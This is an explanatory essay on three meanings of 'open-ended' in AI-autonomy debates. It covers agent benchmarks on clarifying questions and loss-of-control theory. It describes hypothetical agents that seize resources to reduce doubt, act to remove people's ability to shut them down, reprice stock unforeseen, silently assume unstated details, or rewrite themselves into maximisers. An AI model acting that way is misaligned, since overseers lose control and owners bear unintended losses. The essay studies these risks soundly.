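# Three meanings of "open-ended" in debates about AI autonomy: underspecified tasks, unbounded goals and self-generated goals

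## What are the three meanings of "open-ended"?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "open-ended" has at least three meanings. A task is open-ended when nobody has settled what would count as success. A goal is open-ended when more effort would always advance it further, so the work never ends. An AI system is open-ended when it sets its own objectives instead of receiving them from a person. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the confusion matters most in arguments about whether AI could escape human control, because an argument that holds for one meaning may fail for another.

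### Agents, tasks and goals

Most of these debates concern AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, to complete a task or pursue a goal. Definitions differ over how much supervision an agent may have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI that drew on more than 100 experts, reserves the term for systems that work "with little to no human oversight". The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves supervision out of its definition. It treats autonomy, meaning how far developers have designed an agent to act without its user, as a separate choice, and ranks it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In the essay's example, an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching has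 a lot of autonomy, even though its only tool is a calculator and it can do very little.

The second approach is more useful here because the amount of supervision an agent gets can vary independently of how open-ended its work is. Suppose an AI agent runs a small online shop and can edit its pages, set prices, answer customers, order stock and change the site's code. The owner could approve every action while the agent works on a task with no end, or leave it unsupervised on a ten-minute job.

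A task is a piece of work that someone asks for, and its success criterion is the rule for deciding whether the agent has done it. A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions serve. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, any of which would do. That definition fits "the checkout works again" well but fits "as much profit as possible" badly, because profit ranks states of the world without marking any of them as good enough.

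### Three questions to ask of any job

A task is underspecified when there is no agreed way to tell success from failure. For example, a shop owner might ask the shop's agent to "make the front page nicer before Friday's sale." She may have brighter photographs in mind, while the agent may cut the text by half, and no rule settles which of them has understood "nicer". She can judge the page on Friday, but until then the agent has no clear criterion to work towards. The task still ends when the sale starts, whatever the page looks like. A task is also underspecified when the criterion is clear but the instructions leave out something the agent needs to meet it, as with "put the coats on sale at the price we agreed" when the agent has no record of the price.

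A goal is unbounded if more effort can always achieve more. "Maximise total profit" is a fairly precise instruction once the owner and the agent agree on the accounts, since they can then tell which of two months went better. But no amount of profit completes the task, so there is always some reason to send one more email, find one more supplier or spend one more hour on prices. "Raise this month's profit to £5,000" is measured the same way, but it is complete once profit reaches that figure.

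A goal is self-generated if the agent chose it. Suppose the owner goes on holiday and leaves the agent running without instructions, and it decides to translate ten product pages into Spanish. This self-generated goal is neither underspecified nor unbounded, because anyone can check whether each page has a Spanish version, and the work ends when all ten do.

This last question is about who chose the end, not the means. An agent that translates pages because the owner asked for more sales in Spain has picked a means, but the end is still hers. The answer can also be "nobody". Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. No person had given it the goal of reaching that spot, and it would be hard to argue that the agent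 had picked that goal itself. An unassigned goal is one that a system acquires in training without anyone assigning it or deliberately choosing it, so it differs from the holiday translations.

Two of the three distinctions already exist in the literature under other names. Chin and colleagues allow that a goal may be "vague or ill-defined", and they distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. "Open-ended" also has other meanings. One field of machine learning formally defines open-endedness in terms of the novelty of what a system produces. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines "open-ended domains" as environments with "a very large set of possible scenarios", too many for developers to anticipate and test. This term describes the environment an agent works in, so it applies to the live shop, with its emails from strangers and odd payment failures,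 even when the agent's task is small and exact.

### The eight combinations

If we exclude unassigned goals, which nobody chose, each question has two answers, so there are eight possible cases. The shop has an example of each.

| Agreed way to tell success from failure? | Point after which more effort gains nothing? | Who chose the objective? | What the shop's agent is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The owner | Fixing a bug in the checkout until twelve given tests pass |
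| No | Yes | The owner | Making the front page nicer before Friday's sale |
| Yes | No | The owner | Maximising total profit |
| No | No | The owner | Making customers ever happier, with no agreed measure of happiness |
| Yes | Yes | The agent | Translating ten product pages, without instructions |
| No | Yes | The agent | Spending one evening, without instructions, on giving the "About us" page more charm |
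| Yes | No | The agent | Collecting as many newsletter subscribers as possible, without instructions |
| No | No | The agent | Making the shop ever more beautiful, without instructions |

The three senses are logically independent, meaning that whether any two of them apply does not determine whether the third does. Showing that one applies therefore does not prove that another does.

The three meanings are logically independent, but they can still be strongly connected in practice. An agent given a vague instruction has to decide what it means. If it interprets "nicer" as "more clicks", it now has a measurable goal in which a higher number is always better, limited only by the Friday deadline. The agent chose that criterion itself, although the owner chose the task. Experiments are needed to find out how often real agents do this, because a table of possible cases can't show it.

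The bug fix is open-ended in none of the three senses, but it could still be difficult and slow. The bug might take a skilled programmer a week to find, and the job would end when the twelfth test passed. Length and difficulty are separate from open-endedness. The task time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR, tracks how long a task, in skilled human time, a model can complete at a given success rate.

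### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability evaluations test what an AI agent can do, while behavioural evaluations, also called propensity evaluations, test what it tends to do when it has a choice. For the shop, a capability evaluation might test whether the agent can alter the sales records when told to. In a behavioural evaluation, researchers would give the agent access to the records at the end of a bad month, without telling it to change them, and see what it does.

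Papers draw the line between capability and propensity slightly differently. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws it much as above, between what a system can do and what it tends to do. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) defines a capability as what a model can do when someone asks directly under benign conditions, and a propensity as what it tends to do when the user pushes. The distinction matters because, as the paper points out, a test made up only of blatant requests may give two models the same low-risk score when both refuse, even if they behave quite differently once the same manipulation is presented as ordinary advocacy.

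Propensities also affect how well a system does its work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested four, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions outside one's competence, and found that differences in them led to predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities. The paper also notes that AI evaluation has so far concentrated on capabilities. Whether an agent can cope with a vague request is mainly a question of capability, but a high score on difficult tasks does not show whether an agent with no instructions will start a project of its own, or whether an agent with a profit goal will ever decide that it has made enough.

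### Loss of control

The most serious worry about AI agents is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios where one or more general-purpose AI systems end up running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Elsewhere they specify that regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. They say it would require capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a nearly identical definition and also recommends that risk assessors study how often and why systems use such capabilities.

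A competing definition sets the bar a good deal lower. For Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They take this from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguished four kinds of control:

- explicit control, where the system follows orders to the letter
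- implicit control, where it applies common sense to them
- intention-based control, where it works out what people probably want
- delegated control, where it acts on its own view of what people would approve, without waiting for a command

Uuk and colleagues count a failure of implicit or intention-based control as loss of control and set the other two kinds aside.

Imagine that the shop's agent reprices the entire stock overnight, in a way that its developers neither foresaw nor can reliably prevent. Under the definition of Uuk and colleagues this is loss of control. If the owner can switch the agent off at breakfast and restore the old prices, it falls far short of the definition of Bengio and colleagues. The lower bar also brings vague tasks much closer to the danger zone, because common-sense reading of an instruction is exactly what implicit control consists of, and "make it nicer"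 depends on little else. (Uuk and colleagues do narrow the field when they turn to the evidence: they assess only systems that seek power and resist correction.)

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus, including on whether control can be regained. They proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. The overnight repricing would be a deviation. Arguments that AI could escape human control concern a worse situation, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems and cannot easily regain that ability. Calling both "loss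 of control" makes the evidence for the more serious one look stronger than it is.

### An inference that fails

The word "open-ended" causes the same kind of trouble in arguments like the following. AI agents keep getting better at open-ended work. A system with an open-ended goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with a goal that is never finished. Therefore progress on open-ended work is bringing us closer to agents that behave this way.

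The first premise is about underspecified tasks: agents are getting better at jobs that come without a clear success criterion. The second is about unbounded goals. It is a version of instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal. It is disputed whether this claim requires the final goal to be unbounded. Once the precise terms replace "open-ended", the conclusion no longer follows. The shop's agent might become very good at guessing what the owner means by "nicer", finish on Thursday night, and have no use for more money or continued operation.

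An extra premise could repair the argument, for instance that training agents on long, vague tasks tends to give them unbounded goals. That may be true, but it is a claim about training and needs its own evidence, which is easy to overlook when the tasks and the goals are both called "open-ended". The reassuring version of the argument has the same gap. An agent's failure at every vague request doesn't show that unbounded goals are a distant problem, because the same agent could be bad at making something "nicer" and very good at increasing profit, which can be measured from the accounts.

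## When is a task underspecified, and what do AI agents do about it?

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) describes tasks that resist a clear test of success. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wanted to know whether problems that people called "ill structured" were beyond the reach of AI programs. He listed six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, along with a process that a machine could use to apply it. The others require that the solver can represent every state the problem might pass through, every move between states and everything it might learn on the way; that its picture of the outside world is accurate; and that all of this takes a practical amount of computation. A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these features.

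His main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives the size of the family and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. At that point, nobody could test whether a finished design succeeds. The architect adds criteria as the work goes on. When choosing a heating system, for instance, the architect remembers that it must keep the house at 70°F on the coldest expected night, and that smaller problem is well structured. The whole job is still ill structured because new requirements keep turning up.

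Simon saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem, because structure depends partly on the solver. Chess has an exact definition of the best move, but no player can compute it, so a chess program maximises an approximate score instead. He argued that the world mostly presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". Somebody has already done this preparation for every benchmark task, which matters when interpreting test results.

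### Four conditions that people run together

Chess and the house both don't meet Simon's first requirement, chess because nobody can apply its criterion in full and the house because nobody has a criterion yet. People who complain about "vague" tasks often confuse these two conditions with each other, and with simpler cases where someone left something out of the instructions.

| Condition | Instruction to the shop's agent | What would resolve it |
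|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | "Put the coats on sale at the price we agreed", with no record of the price | The owner supplies the price |
| The wording is ambiguous | "Take the old coats off the site", when some are last season's and others are second-hand | The owner says which coats she meant |
| The criterion is hard to check | "Make sure none of our 3,000 product descriptions contains a false claim" | More checking, or a cheaper way to check |
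| Nobody has settled the criterion | "Make the front page nicer", when the owner has nothing particular in mind | The owner decides what she wants, perhaps with the agent's help |

A short message from the owner fixes missing information or ambiguous wording. It doesn't help with the product descriptions, because she and the agent already agree on what a false claim is. Checking 3,000 descriptions is laborious, but the task isn't underspecified. If the agent asks the owner about the front page, she may give no answer or make one up on the spot.

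Researchers' terms don't exactly match these four conditions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings, from underspecification, where it lacks critical information, and tests only underspecification. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term to mean missing information, specifically information without which an expert couldn't produce a successful solution. A good result on "underspecification" is therefore usually about missing information.

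### Removing information on purpose

Researchers measure the effect of missing instructions by removing part of a complete task's instructions and comparing the results. In February 2026, Pu and colleagues at Scale AI did this with long tasks from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and MCP-Atlas (jobs that need several outside tools). They kept only tasks on which agents did reasonably well with complete instructions, so that any later failure would probably be due to the missing instructions.

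A language model then split each set of instructions into pieces and sorted them into four kinds: the goal (what to produce), constraints (limits and thresholds), inputs (which file or system to use) and context (background, such as who "the team" is). It also scored each piece for criticality (how much harm losing it would do) and guessability (how easily an agent could guess it). The priority for removal was criticality × (1 − guessability), so a piece with a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0.5 had a priority of 0.5. The researchers deleted one or two pieces per task and ran agents on the remaining instructions.

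They classed each gap by what happened in those runs. If no run succeeded, the gap was "outcome-critical". If some succeeded and the runs ended in different states, it was "divergent". If every run reached the same successful result, it was "benign", since the agents had evidently worked out the missing information. They discarded cases where the deletion had created a different but complete task, such as when "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users". The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

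This classification fits Simon's point that a problem's structure depends on the solver. A missing file name makes an agent fail only if it never lists the folder, so some of the 121 outcome-critical gaps could be benign for a stronger agent.

Pu and colleagues tested five models, with and without a tool for putting questions to a simulated user. On the 100 MCP-Atlas variants, these were the percentages that each model solved in at least one of three tries:

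| Model | Complete instructions | Information removed | Information removed, questions allowed | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

The scores of 100 come from the selection rule, which included only tasks that those three models had solved at least once. A rerun with complete instructions might well score below 100, so the gap between 78 and 100 is probably not all due to poor questions. The drop to below 50 is too large for this effect to explain.

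The kind of missing information also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of the variants that lacked background context, compared with 37% to 42% of those that lacked a goal, constraint or input. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked clarifying questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

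Asking more questions is not always better, because each one interrupts someone and delays the work. In *ADEPTS*, a set of design principles from Meta, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) say an agent should clarify "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". That is a low bar, since most uncertainty could alter something. Pu and colleagues would have the agent ask only when the expected value of the answer outweighs the burden of getting it. They varied the apparent burden by changing how Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions described the user. When the user was described as present and waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than with no questions. When the user was described as a busy executive, it asked less than half as many questions (124) and gained 16.7 points, about two-thirds as much.

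### Noticing the gap, asking about it and using the answer

An agent can fail to notice that something is missing, ask a useless question, or ignore a useful answer. *Ambig-SWE* tests for these failures separately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 software issues that human reviewers had judged to be well specified and had GPT-4o shorten each one, which removed mostly code snippets and error messages. They compared three settings: the full issue, the short issue with no questions allowed, and the short issue with a simulated user who had the full text and could answer questions. This user also knew which files needed changing, and replied that it didn't have the information when the full text held no answer.

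To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave them a random mix of full and short issues and made questions optional. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time but missed 44% of the short issues. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, it was right 89% of the time and missed 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything under any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, once encouraged, asked about more than nine in ten issues whether or not anything was missing. Only questions from the first three turns counted, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would have counted as a miss.

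In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask clarifying questions. All six models did better than when they could not ask, by as much as 74%, but none matched its performance on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of that performance and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. Some of the difference between models came from the questions they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked four questions per issue and obtained about as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

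The models also differed in how they used the answers. When Qwen 3 Coder learned from the user which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of those issues, compared with 55% of the issues where it hadn't obtained the locations. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that the three abilities don't always go together.

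### Missing information and ambiguous wording

Both studies rely mainly on deleting information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared missing information with ambiguous information, using newer models. The researchers adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, the software that decides what a model reads and runs its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

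They scored whether each run finished the intended task and whether it followed the intended rules, and counted it as a success only if it did both. The figures below are percentages of runs, and only the last column is an estimate.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Success, observed | Success, estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
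| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context, missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in all three areas. The zero at the bottom needs careful interpretation, though, because the evaluator still enforced rules that the agents had never seen. In one scheduling task, for example, the researchers deleted a ban on access from the request but still checked for violations. A careful assistant might stay out of protected files without being told to, so the result is some evidence about how agents handle unstated norms. It doesn't show that agents ignore rules they know about. With complete instructions, they followed the rules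 in 98.7% of runs.

The low score for missing goals also includes runs in which an agent sensibly stopped and asked. Nobody replied to questions in this experiment. The last column is Huang and colleagues' estimate of what replies would have achieved, using this formula for each run:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it didn't, J is the observed result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and F is the share of successes when the same model and harness did the same task with complete instructions. For example, if a run asks a question and fails, but two of the three matching runs with complete instructions succeeded, it counts as two-thirds of a success. A run that never asked keeps its observed result.

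The estimate assumes that the reply supplies all the missing information and that the agent then performs as well as if it had known it from the start. In the other experiments, every *Ambig-SWE* model stayed below its full-information score even when required to ask questions, and most models in LHAW also fell short. The estimated gains, including the increase from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, are therefore probably optimistic.

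The estimates help explain an apparent conflict. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially harmful because agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a complete deletion may be easier to notice. Huang and colleagues observed the reverse, with missing details more harmful than ambiguous ones. But noticing a gap is of little use when nobody answers the agent's questions. With answers included in the estimate, missing goals score higher than ambiguous ones (36.6% against 31.6%), though missing information is still worse for context and constraints.

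How often an agent asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the runs with unclear instructions, while agents in the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. Models that did well with complete instructions didn't reliably do well with unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success with complete instructions but the lowest average when something was unclear.

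### Asking, assuming and not noticing

Software tests reveal at least some wrong guesses, but a long written report can look excellent even when it answers the wrong question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, using deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They removed scope limits, technical terms or stated preferences from research questions, then scored the reports against the complete question. Removing all three cut the scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly.

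One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the surgery was left out of the question, the agent DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But for a question about an eczema drug, the same agent filled in the deleted detail itself and kept a perfect score.

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses into three types: the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing. On the questions with the most detail removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 13% to 18% of the time across the three benchmarks. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two smaller models trained for this work, asked 2% of the time or less. Tongyi DeepResearch showed no sign of noticing in at least 80% of cases. DR Tulu was similar on two benchmarks, but on the third it stated an assumption about half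 the time.

Reports that stated an assumption often lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed nothing. Agents probably state assumptions when the gap in the task description is large, which lowers the score whether or not they state one, so this difference doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

Suppose the shop's owner writes on Friday morning, "Put the winter coats on sale this weekend." She wants 20% off the normal price of £120, which makes £96, but she forgot to say so.

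If the agent asks, she may not see the message until the afternoon, and the sale starts several hours late. She can answer one question in a minute, but six questions about banners, sizes and wording take longer and make her slower to open the next message. An agent that checks the records first may find that every previous sale was 20% off, and then it doesn't need to ask.

If the agent states an assumption, the sale starts on time. Suppose it prices the coats at 30% off, or £84 each, and sends her a note. If ten coats sell before she reads it, the wrong guess costs her £12 a coat, or £120 in total, which she can't recover from the customers. If she reads it within minutes, stating the assumption works out better than asking.

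An agent that doesn't notice the task is underspecified may set the same £84 price without telling the owner. If forty coats sell by Sunday night, the shop makes £480 less than she intended, and she finds out on Monday only if she happens to look. But any of these agents might have guessed 20%, in which case asking would have been the worst choice. The best policy depends on how often the agent guesses well, how quickly the owner reads her messages and whether she can undo the result. Pu and colleagues measured the value of answers and the number of questions, but left a full calculation of this kind to future work.

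### Withheld criteria and criteria that do not exist

All four sets of experiments depend on a complete version of the task that the agent can't see. The evaluator scores the agent against this version, and the simulated user, if there is one, answers from it. In LHAW, the simulated user replies only to questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its own judgement. These tests therefore cover criteria that someone has withheld, but not cases like the architect's, where nobody has settled the criteria.

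Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered using software issues that were vague from the start but decided against it, because those issues have no verified complete version. Without one, they couldn't have told whether an agent did better because its question had supplied information that was really missing.

The restriction also affects what counts as a good question. In later work on training models to ask better questions about software issues, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) call a question answerable if the full issue contains the information and the short one doesn't. They used this and other criteria to train a small model, whose questions matched the success rate of GPT-5's (about 37%) with 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1. The definition is reasonable for bug reports, since users can usually report only what they saw. It would work badly for the shop's front page.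 "What should visitors notice first?" might be the most useful question the agent could ask, because it gets the owner to decide. But if no document contains her answer, the question counts as unanswerable, and training on this definition would discourage it.

Real users seem to develop their criteria as they go. Before building their tests, Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final questions from three junior researchers, who kept rewording their requests to DR Tulu until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The researchers presumably had some of this information in mind from the start, but some may have occurred to them only after they read the first report and saw what was wrong with it. Wen and colleagues treat all of it as information that users omitted, and their scoring gives no credit to a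 report that helped someone find a better question.

Testing agents on tasks with unsettled criteria would need another method, such as having people judge the finished work as a whole, as METR has tried for software. Even then, the judges might disagree about what they wanted.

The coat sale changes in the same way if the owner has no discount in mind. The losses of £120 and £480 came from comparing £84 with the £96 she intended, so they can't be calculated without an intended price. An agent that writes "I've assumed 30%" is then proposing a discount she can accept or change, while an agent that sends no note has decided the discount for her.

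## When does a goal have no stopping point?

The coat sale ends on Sunday night even if the owner never settles on a discount, but the goal of maximising profit has no end. A target, such as £5,000 this month, would give a human manager a stopping point. It may not stop an agent that always picks the action with the best expected result, because such an agent can keep working to make sure it has hit the target.

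### Goals that an agent can finish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out a strict test in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. A goal passes if an agent can satisfy it so fully, with limited effort in a limited region of space and time, that more effort couldn't improve the result. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails because it covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time. Yudkowsky calls a goal that passes a "Task", but "task goal" is a clearer name because a task in the ordinary sense can go on forever.

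Yudkowsky's harder example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. He supposes that Mickey had set a deadline of 1pm, and that the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. This is still not a task goal for a broomstick that maximises its expected score, even though it concerns one cauldron, stops mattering at 1pm and has a top score that a few buckets should reach. The broomstick's cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupted, so it never puts the probability of a full cauldron at exactly 1, and another bucket always raises that probability a little.

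In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between two kinds of system. A genie carries out a high-level command and then pauses until the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range objectives. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book, notes that the line between them is a fine one. A genie ordered to make as many paperclips as possible would never pause, so whether a system behaves like a genie depends partly on the command. Bostrom's "open-ended" could also have any of the term's three meanings.

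Neither distinction determines how closely people watch the system, though one commenter on the Arbital entry says they first took "task AI" to mean an AI that doesn't act on its own.

### Limits on quantity, time, place, effort and side effects

People often call a goal "limited" when it has a limit of one kind and none of the others.

| Limit on | Instruction to the shop's agent | What the instruction leaves open |
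|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Sell 500 coats" | How long to try, and how certain to be that all 500 sales are real |
| Time | "Sell as many coats as you can by Sunday" | How much money and computing power to use before Sunday |
| Place | "Sell as many coats as you can in Spain" | When to stop, and where the money for it may come from |
| Effort | "Spend up to an hour and £50 on selling coats" | What anything set up in that hour does afterwards |
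| Side effects | "Sell as many coats as you can without touching the other pages" | When to stop |

Yudkowsky's test covers space, time and effort, and it implies a limit on quantity because there has to be a best achievable result. It doesn't cover side effects. In his example, a broomstick with a proper task goal could fill its cauldron by 1pm and then destroy the world, because its goal doesn't penalize that. He also warns that an agent built for a small job can still contain an unbounded goal, for example if one subprocess tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible.

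### The million paperclips

A utility function gives every outcome a score, and an expected utility maximiser picks the action whose average score, weighted by probability, is highest. Let *n* be the number of paperclips a factory has made and *r* the number of times the agent has recounted them. Three possible goals for the factory's agent are:

U₁ = *n*

U₂ = 1 if *n* ≥ 1,000,000, and 0 otherwise

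U₃ = U₂ − 0.0005 × *r*

U₁ is unbounded because each clip is worth as much as the last. Bostrom argues that U₂, the natural fix, fails because a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having fallen short. The agent therefore gains more by "counting and recounting the paperclips" than by stopping. He allows for exceptions, such as a goal that also penalises strategies with very wide effects on the world.

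Suppose the agent is 99% sure it has made enough clips, and each recount cuts its remaining doubt by 90%. Counting alone adds no clips, so suppose also that it makes up any shortfall it finds.

| Recounts | Probability of a million clips (expected U₂) | Gain from the last recount | Expected U₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.9985 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9989 |
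| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99849 |

Each recount gains a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero, so an agent with U₂ and nothing else to do keeps counting. With U₃ it stops after two recounts, because a third would add 0.00009 and incur a penalty of 0.0005. The size of the penalty hardly matters, as long as it is above zero and covers everything the agent does to become more certain. If it were 50,000 times smaller, the agent would make six recounts instead of two.

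It is generous to assume that each recount removes nine tenths of the doubt. If the agent doubts its camera, even a hundred recounts through that camera won't reduce the doubt, and it needs a second camera or a different method. In the passage that the philosopher John Danaher discusses for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Bostrom imagines the agent building a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed. He therefore classes the example as "infrastructure profusion", where an AI turns more and more of the world into equipment for a modest goal.

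Human managers don't recount forever, mostly because they want the time for other things. The right kind of time limit can partly solve the problem for limited goals in the same way. An agent told to "make a million clips as soon as possible" can keep checking forever after making them. If it is told to "make a million clips today", it has either succeeded or failed by midnight, and no later checking can change that. Before its deadline, though, the broomstick can still pour in as much water as it can carry. A ten-minute deadline would leave an agent little time to do much, but it wouldn't make the agent want less.

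A repeated quota may also be safer than a single one. Suppose an agent must make a million clips every year, and after ten recounts its doubt that it has met this year's quota is one in a trillion. Seizing a neighbouring factory to check further might provoke people into shutting the agent down, which would make it miss next year's quota. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that is about a million times greater than its doubt about this year's, so the agent leaves the factory alone. An agent with a single quota, already met, would lose nothing by being shut down. This restraint depends on other people being able to resist, however. An agent strong enough to remove that risk might decide to do so, which is another case of instrumental convergence, the argument that many goals favour removing such risks.

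All of this assumes an agent that calculates expected utility and acts on the result, however small the gain. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, Young (2026) asked on the online forum LessWrong how a real model would come to be like that. In the discussion, Young objected that nobody has observed models turning into maximisers to reduce their uncertainty, and that models trained to "be helpful" now "stop just fine". The objection is fair for current systems, but it does not refute Bostrom's argument for any system that does maximise. Young also accepts that a model trained to maximise user engagement would have no natural stopping point.

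### Agents that settle for "good enough"

If the trouble comes from chasing the last fraction of a percent, the agent could ignore that fraction. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, the economist who described ill-structured problems, coined the word. In Yudkowsky's version, the broomstick carries out any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. He thinks this finally makes a task goal, because once a plan meets the threshold, more laborious plans wouldn't satisfy the rule any better.

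But the rule doesn't exclude laborious plans either. Flooding the workshop also gives a better than 95% chance of a full cauldron. In Danaher's account, Bostrom made the same objection, that nothing guarantees the AI will reach 95% in a way people would find natural. A satisficer's behaviour depends on which acceptable plan it picks, and the threshold doesn't determine that. If it picks the first one it thinks of, that plan might be harmless.

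Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, went further. A satisficer that can modify itself, Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, has an easy way to meet its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. His argument starts from an inequality, where E means expected value and U is the utility function:

E(U, if an agent maximising U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists)

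A maximiser of a utility function U always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the maximiser does at least as well by U. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated plan that clears its threshold. Turning itself into a maximiser would also clear the threshold, because the maximiser could carry out that plan or a better one. If rewriting itself takes less work than carrying out the plan, rewriting is the easier way for the satisficer to meet its threshold.

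The inequality is sound, but it shows only that self-modification is acceptable to the satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. Several commenters on Armstrong's post objected that an agent that already expects to clear its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would itself satisfy the requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not. One commenter gave an example in which remaining a satisficer is not enough. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Once she has won, Sally will accept the 9, because 9 is enough. Before the toss, therefore, she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so she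 rewrites herself as one.

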